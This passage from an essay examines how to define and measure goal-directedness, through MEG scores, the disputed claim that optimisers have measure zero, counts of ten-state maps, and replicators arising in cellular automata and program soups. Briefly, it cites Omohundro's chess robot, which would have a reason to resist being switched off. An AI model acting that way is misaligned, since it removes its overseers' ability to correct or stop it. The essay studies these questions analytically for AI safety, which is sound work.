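When the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the best score over a set of candidate goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG with known and unknown goals on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a corner while a wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the target area, the score for the true goal fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal. The score with an unknown goal stayed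 high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so behaved as if its goal were to reach only those squares.

Shah's problem returns if the set of candidate goals is too broad. The mouse that always goes left gets a perfect score if going left counts as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they score goals over other variables, such as where the cheese ends up. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful.

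### Five tests, a thermostat and a language model

Writers on goal-directedness in philosophy, psychology and AI safety come back to the same five expectations. They work as tests of a proposed definition, and one can also put them to a particular system:

1. Restricted goals: not every utility function counts as a goal.
2. Explanation: the more goal-directed a system is, the more an explanation by goals gains on a mechanical one.
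3. Generalisation: the system adapts when its surroundings change. Psychologists separate goal-directed action from habit in much the same way.
4. Far-sightedness: more goal-directed systems take account of more distant consequences. This expectation comes almost entirely from AI safety, since a system that plans one minute ahead can still have a goal in Dennett's sense.
5. Competence: the system needs some minimal ability to reach its goal, and beyond that the speed and economy with which it gets there matter more than how often it succeeds. A bad chess player wants to win as much as a good one does.

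A thermostat passes the test of restricted goals, because its goal concerns only the room and can be stated in one line. Explaining its behaviour by that goal adds almost nothing, for the reason Orseau and colleagues gave. It adapts to a cold night or an open window, but if the heater breaks, it keeps sending the same signal and doesn't switch to another source of heat. A simple thermostat has no far-sightedness, because it reacts only to the present temperature. It is competent enough to pass the last test, though it may overshoot because it doesn't anticipate. Overall, it is goal-directed to a small degree.

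Any goal attributed to a language model has to concern something its text affects, because goals about the text itself are trivial. If a user asks a model to repair a program and lets it edit the files, a natural candidate is that the program should pass its tests. MacDermott and colleagues add that some systems receive their goal as part of their input, and that an analysis fully captures their goal-directedness only if it includes the instruction among its variables. Otherwise, a model that repairs a program at one user's request and deletes it at another's seems to have no consistent aim.

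Explaining such a model's behaviour by goals can make it much easier to predict, as with AlphaGo's network, because nobody can predict an edit by reading billions of parameters. One could test generalisation by disabling the tool the model was using and seeing whether it found another way to the same result. Far-sightedness depends on the task, since answering a factual question requires little looking ahead, while managing a project requires looking months ahead. Competence is harder to test, because a model that fails may lack either the ability or the persistence, and researchers who score language models have to separate the two. The same network could do well on these tests under one instruction and badly under another, so the tests apply to the model together with its instruction and tools.

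MEG does poorly on generalisation because it covers only the situations that the system encounters. If a mouse has learned to follow anything yellow, and cheese is the only yellow object in its maze, its score for cheese equals its score for yellow things. An experimenter could tell the two goals apart by adding a yellow block of wood. MacDermott and colleagues suggested such interventions as future work.

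### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, rather than a property of the system alone.

Three of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases concern MEG directly. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. In another, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In all three, random behaviour does as well as the best behaviour. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because everything the mouse might do is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This seems the weakest part of their argument, because MEG is zero in each example, and a mouse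 in a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether it likes cheese. The examples do show that a MEG of zero doesn't prove that a system has no goal, as MacDermott and colleagues say themselves.

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. Each added condition makes a new goal, and the same behaviour may fit many of them. In the grid with the cliff, for example, the agent looked more strongly directed at a narrower goal than at the one it had been given.

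Another objection is that MEG assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff, and an observer needs to know what each mouse believes about the other to interpret the move. Methods that drop the assumption exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

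Looking for a goal inside the system might avoid relying on the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. They take this to mean that the same goal can be implemented in so many ways that it leaves no distinctive pattern in the weights. The experiment gives limited support for that conclusion, because sorting points into two groups barely counts as pursuing a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier they used may explain the failure.

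A measure can be informative even if every measure is relative to an observer's choices. Speed is relative too. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but there is a correct answer once someone has stated the frame of reference. Likewise, two people who agree on the candidate goals, the variables and the surroundings will calculate the same MEG for the mouse, and can compare it with the MEG of another mouse in the same maze. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as practical tools, if researchers state their assumptions prominently and keep to suitable settings.

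Granularity also casts more doubt on which goal a system has than on whether it has one. Observers may disagree about whether the mouse wants cheese, food or something yellow, but still agree that it reliably pursues whatever is at that end of the row.

### What a count of goal-directed systems depends on

Any claim that goal-directed systems are common or rare depends on choices such as which goals count, and different choices can give any answer from none to all. For example, if a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and always does the same thing in the same situation, it can follow only four rules: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. If reaching the cheese is the only goal that counts, one of the four rules achieves it every time. If avoiding the cheese and ending up on a particular side also count as goals, each of the four rules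 perfectly optimises for one of them.

The gap widens quickly in larger worlds. In the grid of Orseau and colleagues, only one rule in 280 trillion would fit a goal that required a particular move in each of the 24 situations. With Shah's construction, every one of those rules fits some goal.

The threshold for counting a system as goal-directed matters as much as the list of goals. Suppose the mice in a large population differ in their chance of going towards the cheese, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a mouse must go towards the cheese every time to count as goal-directed, essentially none of them qualify, but a fifth qualify if at least 80% of the time is enough. That fraction also depends on the assumption that the chances are evenly spread.

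For the argument that AI is dangerous, the definition of a goal-directed system should exclude thermostats without requiring a system to maximise a single fixed function perfectly. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it sometimes lost its queen by mistake.

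## Whether optimisers are rare among all possible systems

The claim that optimisers are vanishingly rare takes up one paragraph in the discussion section of *The Hot Mess of AI*. Hägele and colleagues offered it as a motivation for their experimental results, and said that they had not explored the mechanism in theory or by experiment. Their argument has three steps:

1. A language model is a dynamical system.
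2. The dynamical systems that act as optimisers of a fixed loss have measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems.
3. Nobody should therefore expect an AI to act as an optimiser without considerable effort, or expect this to be easier to train into a model than other properties.

The first step is true but gives the conclusion little support, because every optimiser is also a dynamical system. Flint's program for finding √2, for example, is both. When Hägele and colleagues write that language models before reinforcement learning are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers", they must be contrasting them with systems that somebody has trained to bring about an outcome. So the argument depends on the second step and on whether the third follows from it. In the accompanying post, Hägele and colleagues left out the phrase "measure zero" and wrote only that it is extremely difficult to make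 a generic dynamical system act as a coherent optimiser.

### What "measure zero" could mean

In everyday spaces, measure is length, area or volume. A line drawn across a square has measure zero because it takes up none of the area. A dart that lands at a random point in the square has zero probability of landing exactly on the line, although the line contains infinitely many points. But any strip around the line has some area, however thin, so the dart has some chance of landing within a millimetre of the line.

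The space of all dynamical systems is much bigger than a square, where two numbers specify a point. If a system's state is a position on a line, its rule has to give a speed for each of infinitely many positions. The space of such rules has infinitely many dimensions and no equivalent of area.

*Prevalence* (Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, 1992) explains why a measure like area can't tell us what fraction of an infinite-dimensional space of rules a set takes up. Such a measure should give a set the same size after it is shifted without changing its shape. Take a ball in the space, meaning all the rules within some distance of a given rule, and pack it with balls a quarter as wide. In a plane at most 16 would fit, since each has a sixteenth of the area. In a space with infinitely many dimensions, infinitely many fit without overlapping, and all of them must have the same size. If the large ball has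 a finite size, each small one must have size zero. But a list of such small balls can cover the whole space, so the whole space would have size zero too. Otherwise, every ball is infinitely large, and the fraction still can't be calculated.

One can instead choose a probability distribution over rules, but then shifting a set changes its size, and whether the set counts as rare depends on the distribution chosen. Hunt and colleagues proposed a definition of rarity that does not rely on a single distribution. They call a set "shy" if, for some limited family of rules, a random draw has zero probability of landing in the set, however the set is shifted. A property holds for "almost every" rule if the exceptions are shy.

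The second step of the argument is correct by this standard if an optimiser of a fixed loss is a system that never raises the loss. Suppose the loss has a single lowest point. An optimiser must stand still there, since any movement would raise the loss. Now take any rule and add a constant push in one direction, with its strength picked at random from an interval. At most one strength makes the system stand still at that point, and the probability of picking it is zero. The rules that stand still at the point are therefore shy, and so are the exact optimisers of this loss, which are all among them.

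The proof works only because the requirement is exact. Suppose a system's state is a number x between −1 and 1, the loss is x², and the system moves towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero. If a constant push of 0.01 to the right is added, the system settles at 0.01. It no longer optimises x² exactly, because if it starts at zero it moves away and raises the loss from 0 to 0.0001. But it still ends up very close to the minimum from every starting point.

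In Flint's terms it remains an optimising system, with everything within 0.1 of zero as its target set. Any system whose rule differs from the original by less than 0.1 at every point is also an optimising system with this target set. These rules fill a ball in the space of rules, and Hunt and colleagues proved that no shy set contains a ball. Optimisers that come close to the minimum therefore do not have measure zero in this sense, although exact optimisers do.

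In practice, people use the looser standard. A computer rounds its numbers, so Flint's program can never rest exactly at √2. The algorithm that trains a language model estimates the slope of the loss from a sample of text, and some of its steps raise the loss over the whole body of text. The exact definition would exclude this algorithm, even though it is the standard example of an optimiser in machine learning.

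"Going downhill" is also ambiguous. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* separates gradient systems, which always move in the direction of steepest descent, from systems with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the system evolves. A state that spirals into the middle of a bowl, for example, keeps getting lower without taking the steepest route. The post by Hägele and colleagues mentions "monotonic progress toward a goal", which suggests that they meant the weaker, Lyapunov requirement. For a fixed loss with one lowest point, the systems that meet either requirement form a shy set.

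A property can survive small changes and still be rare. Hunt and colleagues describe an example that the mathematician Arnold studied, in which a point jumps around a circle, each time by a fixed angle plus a small push that depends on its position. For some angles there is a stable cycle, a repeating sequence of positions that draws in nearby points. Such angles lie arbitrarily close to every angle, and each can be changed slightly without losing the stable cycle. Yet when the push is very weak, an angle picked at random is very unlikely to have one. So although the argument about small changes shows that approximate optimisers aren't negligible in the way that exact ones are, we can't use it to estimate how common they are.

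One could also measure volume among the settings of a network's parameters. This volume is well defined because there are finitely many parameters, but many settings can compute the same function, so functions computed by a larger share of the settings get more weight. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the effect with the loss a²b² for two parameters a and b. The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the loss is at most 0.0001 for about 5.6% of settings. For the loss a² + b², which is zero only when both parameters are zero, the share is about 0.008%. The perfect settings have no area in either case, but a random draw is about 700 times as likely to come this close to perfect with the first loss.

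### Counting every system with ten states

If systems have a finite number of states, we can count how many of the possible systems are optimisers. The following example doesn't come from the papers in the dispute. Suppose a system has ten states, and a map gives the next state for each of them. A state may be followed by itself, in which case the system stays there. Each of the ten states has ten possible next states, so there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible maps.

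| What the map has to do | Number of maps | Share with 10 states | Share with 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a better state at every step, by one given ranking, until it rests at the best | 9! = 362,880 | 0.004% | 1 in 10⁴⁴ |
| End at one given state from every start | 10⁸ | 1% | 0.01% |
| End at some single state from every start | 10⁹ | 10% | 1% |
| End at a resting state from every start, possibly a different one for different starts | 11⁹ ≈ 2.36 billion | 24% | 2.7% |

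For the first row, rank the states from 1, the best, to 10, the worst. State 1 has to stay where it is. State 2 can only move to state 1, state 3 can move to either of the two better states, and so on up to state 10, which has nine options. This gives 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 9 = 9! possible combinations of moves. For N states the share is (N − 1)!/Nᴺ.

The second row drops the condition that every step must be an improvement. For example, if the states A, B and C are ranked from best to worst, the map that sends B to C and C to A belongs in the second row but not the first, because a system starting at B gets worse before it gets better. To count these maps, draw an arrow from each state to the next. If every path ends at the given state, the arrows form a tree, a network in which exactly one route joins any two points. Any tree also has only one arrangement of arrows in which they all lead to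 the given state. By Cayley's formula, N labelled points can form Nᴺ⁻² different trees. Dividing by Nᴺ, the number of possible maps, gives 1/N², which is 1% for ten states.

In the third row, any of the ten states may be the final one, so there are ten times as many maps and the share is 1/N. The fourth row allows several resting states but no endless cycles. We can count these maps by adding an eleventh point and redirecting each resting state's arrow to it. Every path of arrows now ends at the new point, so the arrows form a tree with eleven points, and Cayley's formula gives 11⁹ such trees. The general share is (N + 1)ᴺ⁻¹/Nᴺ.

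The share of maps that count as optimisers ranges from about one in 28,000 to almost one in four, depending on the definition. The gap is much wider with 100 states, because the share of strict optimisers falls exponentially as the number of states, N, grows, whereas the other shares fall only in proportion to 1/N or 1/N².

Most of the difference comes from whether the loss is fixed before looking at the map. Any map in the third row moves strictly downhill on some loss, because one can define the loss as the number of steps left before the map reaches its final state. If the loss is chosen first, 0.004% of the maps are strict optimisers of it. This rises to 10% if one may look at the map and then choose a loss with a single minimum. If the loss is also allowed to stay level, every map qualifies, since a loss that is the same everywhere never rises. Similarly, a theorem by the mathematician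 Conley implies that, in continuous systems with a bounded, closed state space, every flow runs downhill on some function except where it keeps returning, or nearly returning, to where it was.

Hägele and colleagues specified a fixed loss, and on that definition their claim is roughly right even in the finite case. But a system that reliably reaches a harmful outcome by a roundabout route would be just as dangerous as a strict optimiser, so the second and third rows are more relevant. The systems in those rows are uncommon in this example, but not vanishingly rare.

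### Rare things that people build anyway

Even if optimisers were as rare as the first row suggests, that wouldn't make AI unlikely to be one. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls the measure-zero claim vacuous and relies on Claude Opus 4.5 for the refutation. Claude argued that nearly every interesting property has measure zero, including the ability to produce grammatical English or do arithmetic. The same reasoning would therefore imply that language models cannot write coherent text.

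The rarity of good text among random strings is almost no guide to how often a trained model will produce it. Suppose that at each point in a text, 100 of the 50,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary would be an acceptable continuation. A random string of ten tokens would then be acceptable about once in 10²⁷ tries. Yet language models write acceptable strings of thousands of tokens because their developers trained them to predict real text.

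The paper's last author, Sohl-Dickstein, replied that this was correct "and is the point". He wrote that nearly every property people want in a dynamical system is rare, and that they almost always have to work hard to get it. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics, and agree that nobody gets an optimiser by accident from a uniform random draw. Given this agreement, the argument supports only the modest claim that making an AI act as an optimiser takes effort, as does making it do anything else of interest.

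### Which systems to count

The reference-class problem underlies this exchange. A reference class is a weighted set of systems from which one treats a given system as a random draw. A language model belongs to many such classes. It is a dynamical system, a neural network of a certain design, a network trained to predict text, and perhaps a network that developers have also rewarded for finishing long tasks. The share of optimisers may differ between these classes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

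The share of optimisers among the ten-state maps can depend heavily on which maps are counted as possible. If some process, such as friction, prevents the system from ever moving to a worse state, then state 1 has one option, state 2 has two, and so on up to state 10, which has all ten. This leaves 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible maps. The restriction removes none of the 9! strict optimisers, so their share rises from 0.004% to 10%.

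In general, the more someone knows about how a system came to exist, the narrower the reference class they should use. Working clocks are a negligible share of all possible arrangements of brass, but that share is irrelevant to someone buying a clock, who knows it was made to keep time. Someone who knew only that an object was a dynamical system might reasonably start from a broad class, although they would still have to choose how to weight the systems in it. People know much more than that about language models, so they should use a narrower class. However, narrow classes are much harder to count. Nobody can list the networks that reinforcement learning might produce and check which of them pursue goals.

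The answer also depends on what the system includes. A model that only writes text makes the text longer with each token, so the text never returns to an earlier state and has little chance to recover from a disturbance in Flint's sense. If the model can edit a program's files, the model and files together may move towards a working program from many different starting points. Counting rules for extending texts could therefore give a different answer about the same network than counting rules for models acting on files.

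### The older dispute about random minds

An earlier essay, *Against Instrumental Convergence*, started a similar dispute about "mindspace", the set of all possible minds. It claimed that most minds are not utility maximisers in the usual sense. It accepted that every agent may maximise some utility function but argued, much as Shah did, that such a function merely encodes the agent's behaviour and supports no simple conclusions. Humans pursue goals such as money, but on this view those goals are a small fraction of what determines their behaviour.

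The essayist went on to say that most possible minds share no property unless someone has selected for it. People searching for a mind able to run a paperclip factory would probably find one that ran it just well enough to pass their test. Some possible minds would go on to turn the universe into paperclips, but others would run the factory and then shut down, or write Harry Potter fan fiction in their spare time. The essayist concluded that random searches of the space of possible minds are relatively safe.

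One reader objected that a claim about what a random program is likely to do is largely meaningless without a stated distribution, because for any such claim somebody can construct a distribution that makes it true. This is also the objection to "measure zero", and it seems right. The table of ten-state maps assumes that every map is equally likely, and different weights could change any of its percentages to almost any value between 0 and 100.

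The essayist doubted that the choice of distribution mattered much, but proposed taking all Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computer programs, weighted by length, discarding those that fail a simple test, such as labelling a set of cat pictures correctly, and drawing from the rest. The essayist compared machine learning to picking a random point on a world map and going to the nearest place two kilometres above sea level, where the high place reached is random even though the search isn't.

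This distribution may undermine the essayist's conclusion. Weighting by length usually means that each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program 100 bits longer than another is about 10³⁰ times less likely. The short programs that pass the test therefore get nearly all the weight. A program that works out what to do from a goal could well be shorter than one that lists the right response to every situation. Another reader pointed to an argument that programs which reason about consequences probably dominate a search of this kind. The essayist had also allowed that simple maximisers might be the smallest minds that pass. Nobody in the discussion proved whether such programs dominate, but the choice of distribution matters more than the essayist thought.

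One can apply the same procedure of drawing and filtering to the ten-state maps, with equal weights. A map passes the test if a system that starts in state 10 comes to rest in state 1. About 3% of maps pass. Of those, about a third are reliable, meaning that they bring every state to rest in state 1, compared with 1% of all maps. Testing one starting state therefore makes reliable maps more than thirty times as common, although the essayist would be right that most of the maps that pass do no more than the test demands. Strict optimisers become more common by the same factor, but they are still only 0.12% of the maps that pass because they were so rare to begin with.

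Others objected that real AI isn't random, because people choose programs to achieve things. The essayist replied that an AI that does something is different from an AI with the goal of doing it, and that a plain neural network contains no utility function even though its developers used one to build it. Hubinger and colleagues drew the same distinction between a search that produces a network and a search inside it. The essayist counted even the Go program AlphaZero as a random draw from the programs that are good at Go, and human beings as a random draw from the machines that are good at not dying. The essayist thought the selection wasn't intentional enough to matter in either case.

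That reply removes most of what made the original claim interesting. If a random mind is any mind that some process has selected for success, the size of mindspace no longer matters, and the dispute is about what the selection favours. Whether training neural networks favours goals depends on how training works, and we can't determine that by counting possible minds.

### Whether developers are making the effort

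The critic thought it might be trivially true that nobody should expect coherent optimisers to arise without considerable effort, but wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already making that effort.

Sohl-Dickstein answered that the critic had confused a model's total error with how that error divides between consistent mistakes and variation between attempts. Companies work very hard to reduce the total, but in his view they put no meaningful pressure on the division. For example, a company that rewards only success has no reason to prefer either of two models that each fail in ten runs out of a hundred, one always in the same way and the other in ten different ways.

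He seems right about that, but his answer narrows the claim a lot. He wrote that he expects models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve as they get smarter. He considers it an open question whether models that fall short will consistently pursue a wrong outcome or pursue no consistent outcome. Someone could accept all of this and still expect capable AI systems to be strongly goal-directed.

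The critic also argued that it is easier to train a model to act as an optimiser than to give it other properties, and linked to an article giving reasons. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the article doesn't settle which property comes sooner. A model trained to zero loss on a task would be a perfect optimiser, but it would also be perfectly aligned with the goal it was trained on. The disagreement is about models that are powerful but imperfect.

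The measure-zero argument can't settle that disagreement, because pursuing the intended outcome is a rare property too. If anything, counting favours unintended outcomes. Among the ten-state maps, 10% end at the same state from every start, but only 1% end at the intended state, so nine out of ten of the maps that reliably reach a single state reach the wrong one. This is poor evidence that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals, just as the original argument is poor evidence that they will pursue none, because developers train their models towards particular outcomes rather than picking them at random.

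## How goal-directed systems arise in nature and simulation without a designer

Living things are the most familiar goal-directed systems that nobody designed. A bacterium swims towards water with more oxygen, a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched, and a tadpole turns into a frog. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who called goal-directed behaviour "extremely widespread in the organic world" and gave examples including migration, feeding, courtship and the growth of an embryo.

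Goal-directed behaviour seems to be rare in lifeless matter, although this impression comes from examples, not a count. Most of the obvious cases are simple attractors, like a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl. A somewhat better example appears in Kipping (2020), *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*. As the Sun grows brighter, silicate rocks on Earth weather faster and remove more carbon dioxide from the air. This weakens the greenhouse effect, so the planet warms less than it otherwise would. But if weathering stopped working, this process would not switch to another way of cooling the planet, whereas a salmon can swim round a fallen tree that blocks its path.

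Okasha doubts that all the biological cases belong together. A salmon finding its stream and a salamander regrowing a leg have very different mechanisms, and understanding one doesn't help a biologist understand the other. People also tend to see purposes where there are none, so the cases may be alike only in reminding us of someone trying to do something. This doubt matters less for the question of how common optimisers are. A salmon reaches its stream from many places in the ocean and corrects its course on the way, which is enough to meet Flint's definition regardless of why people group these cases.

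### Feedback

In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow offered an account of such behaviour that requires neither a mind nor a designer. They belonged to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, and they closely associated purposeful behaviour with negative feedback. A system with negative feedback responds to its distance from some state by acting to reduce that distance. In the simplest case, it removes a fixed fraction k of the remaining error at every step:

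next error = (1 − k) × present error

If a room is 8 degrees too cold and k is 0.5, the error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. The same rule works from any starting temperature, and it works again after somebody opens a window.

If k is 2.5, however, each correction is far too strong. The room goes from 8 degrees too cold to 12 degrees too warm, then 18 too cold, and the error keeps growing. Rosenblueth and his colleagues called such cases undamped feedback. They are awkward for anyone who identifies goals by success, because the machine seems to aim at a temperature it never reaches. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the problem of failure. Another example is a cat that crouches at a mousehole when no mouse comes out. The cat's actual behaviour fits the goal of catching a bird just as well as the goal of catching a mouse.

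A cat can be hunting mice even when none appears, so a count of goal-directed systems based on observed success will miss some of them. Including them takes experiments or a good theory of how they work, because it depends on what they would do in other circumstances, such as whether the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that the most obvious ways of defining goal-directedness by what a system would do either run into counterexamples or become empty.

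Later writers in this tradition replaced feedback with two more general conditions. A system is plastic if it reaches an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it corrects for disturbances along the way. Flint's definition is similar. Neither condition depends on how the system came to exist, so a machine that formed by accident could be as goal-directed as one built in a factory. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added a further condition to exclude the marble in the bowl, but Okasha thinks no version of the account has both excluded the marble and handled the cases of failure.

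### Patterns in simulated worlds

Simulations let researchers look for optimisers in worlds whose rules include no goals. In the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, each cell of an infinite grid is either alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The starting pattern determines everything that follows.

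In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar adapted Flint's ideas to this world. They call a pattern robust for some property, within a chosen set of surroundings, if the board eventually has that property in every one of those surroundings. They then compared some well-known patterns with Flint's examples:

- A block is a square of four live cells. It stays the same for ever on an empty board, but a collision can easily destroy it. Like a bottle cap, it persists without optimising.
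- A glider travels diagonally across the board. Like a satellite, it doesn't return to its old course after something deflects it.
- An eater absorbs gliders that run into it and regains its own shape, so the board ends up containing only the eater. Like a ball in a valley, it is an optimising system, though a weak one.

A hypothetical "mobile eater" that moves around searching for other patterns to consume would be a stronger optimiser. Krakovna and Kumar didn't estimate how often any of these patterns arises from a random board.

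They also had to correct one of their examples. They had counted the empty board as an optimising system because a few stray live cells added to it soon die out. But stray cells also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so by that standard every finite pattern would be an optimising system. Whether a pattern qualifies therefore depends on which disturbances one tries, and disturbances that never touch the pattern are a poor test.

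In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in Lenia that hold together, move, and survive collisions with obstacles. Lenia is a relative of the Game of Life in which cell values can vary smoothly and adjustable numbers determine the rule. Nothing in Lenia corresponds to a body, a sense organ or a brain, so a pattern can detect an obstacle only through the damage the obstacle does to it.

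The random search tried 117,000 combinations of rule and starting pattern. About 1% produced a compact pattern that lasted, and only 30 produced one that also moved. Of those 30 moving patterns, 20 survived more than 95% of the obstacle tests, or about one for every 5,900 combinations tried.

The guided search set its own targets. It picked a position slightly further away than earlier patterns had reached, then used gradient descent to adjust the settings that had come closest until a pattern arrived there. Once the patterns could travel far enough, the targets lay in an area with randomly placed obstacles. Using the same number of simulations as the random search, 117,000, the guided search returned 1,600 combinations of settings. Of these, 486 produced moving patterns and 261 produced robust ones, about thirteen times as many as the random search found. Many of the 261 were derived from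 one another, so they are not independent discoveries, but nine of ten separate searches found at least one.

Two thirds of the moving patterns that turned up at random were already robust, so getting a pattern to move coherently at all seems to have been the hard part, though this conclusion is tentative because there were only 30 patterns. The best patterns from the guided search also coped with new conditions, such as dead ends, up to 48 obstacles, and cells that updated at random times, but fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them.

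These patterns recover their shape and keep moving after many kinds of damage, so they are optimising systems with their own form as the target. They are not search-based optimisers, because nothing in them compares options. They also don't clearly pursue a position. Hamon and colleagues used positions as targets for the search, but their obstacle tests recorded whether a pattern survived, not whether it reached a particular position. Only the random search is evidence of how often such patterns appear without a designer, because people wrote the guided search's objective.

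### Replication, variation and selection

Organisms are far more complex than anything in these grids, and they are not the result of blind sampling. Natural selection produces them, and it needs only three things:

1. Replication. Something makes copies of itself, and the copies can make further copies.
2. Variation. Some copies differ from the original and pass the difference on.
3. Selection. Some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ.

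Suppose one bacterium in a million has a mutation that makes it swim towards food, and that bacteria with this mutation leave 10% more descendants per generation than the rest. Unless the swimmers die out by chance early on, the ratio of swimmers to non-swimmers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. They make up half of the population after about 145 generations, without anyone having compared the two designs or decided that swimming is better.

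Repeating this can build things that would practically never appear in one step. Suppose an ability requires ten mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million. The chance of all ten occurring in a single birth is one in 10⁶⁰. But if each mutation is useful on its own, a population with a million births per generation will produce each about once a generation, and one can spread before the next arrives. The argument fails where the intermediate stages are useless or harmful.

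Selection doesn't always lead to optimisers. In surroundings that never changed, a rigid response would do as well as a flexible one and might use fewer resources. But food moves, temperatures vary and predators turn up, so an organism that corrects for such changes tends to leave more descendants than one that doesn't. This is a reason to expect plastic and persistent behaviour in evolved systems. It doesn't apply to rocks, because a rock that recovers from a disturbance doesn't leave more rocks like itself.

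### What selection does and what organisms do

Okasha notes that evolution itself has no plan, although its products show goal-directed behaviour. In the bacteria example, the population moves towards "nearly all swimmers" from any starting share of swimmers above zero, and it would do so again if someone removed most of them. In that limited sense, it is an optimising system as long as conditions stay the same. If the food ran out, swimming would waste energy, and the population would start moving the other way. Selection does not keep to a fixed target when conditions change, and nothing in it represents an objective or looks ahead.

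An organism's goal can also differ from what its ancestors were selected for. Small freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day, which keeps them in roughly constant light. According to Okasha, this behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that goes along with light, such as safety from predators. But a lamp could presumably make the plankton move even in a tank without predators, so their goal, as far as their behaviour reveals one, is a certain brightness rather than safety.

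Evolution also doesn't usually produce organisms that search through plans. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* scan the terrain and then take long detours to their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments suggest that they find the right path by following a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they seem to be planning. Rats may be different, judging by a test that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed. An animal learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive. If the animal keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. Its action counts as goal-directed only if it depends on whether the animal still wants the outcome and on what it has learned about how the action produces that outcome. Dickinson argued that rats pass, although Okasha thinks his criteria may be too strict. So optimising systems in Flint's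 sense are found throughout biology, while search-based optimisers are probably confined to some animals with nervous systems, and researchers disagree about which.

### Self-replicating programs

Selection can't start until something replicates. Many simulations of evolution skip this difficulty. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Ray started with a self-copying program he had written. Mutation and competition then produced parasites and cooperating programs. The paper also describes the computer scientist John Koza's finding that random search could produce self-replicating programs in the language Lisp. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea of undesigned replicators back to Nils Barricelli's earlier simulations of simple interacting elements.

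*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) is a larger-scale study of how replicators first appear. Its "soup" contains 131,072 programs, each initially a random string of 64 bytes. In every epoch, or round, the computer picks pairs of programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one 128-byte program, and splits it again. The language has commands for copying bytes, so programs can rewrite themselves and their partners. The simulation does not score or reward programs for what they do.

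A replicator in this world is a short loop that copies one byte of itself into the other program, moves along one position, and repeats. One replicator that appeared in the experiments copied itself backwards, which worked because its instructions read the same in both directions.

The researchers detected replicators by compressing the whole soup, since many copies of one program take up much less space than random strings. They ran each of four conditions 1,000 times:

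| Condition | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|
| Random soup, 16,000 epochs, with mutation | 40% |
| Random soup, 16,000 epochs, no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | About 50% |
| Random soup, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random soup plus one hand-written replicator, 128 epochs | 22% |

The short runs test whether replicators were present from the start. A replicator present at the start takes over in about a fifth of such runs, but only 3 in 1,000 random soups showed a takeover, so most of the replicators in the long runs must have arisen later. The runs without mutation show that replicators can arise without random changes from outside. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

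A follow-up by two of the same researchers and three colleagues has undercut part of that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a single replicator before it spreads. They could then compare the interacting soup with programs that a computer simply made up at random:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
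| Every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, at the frequencies an interacting soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands on average | 450,000 |
| The same, with a byte value that helps with alignment added to the commands | 94,000 |

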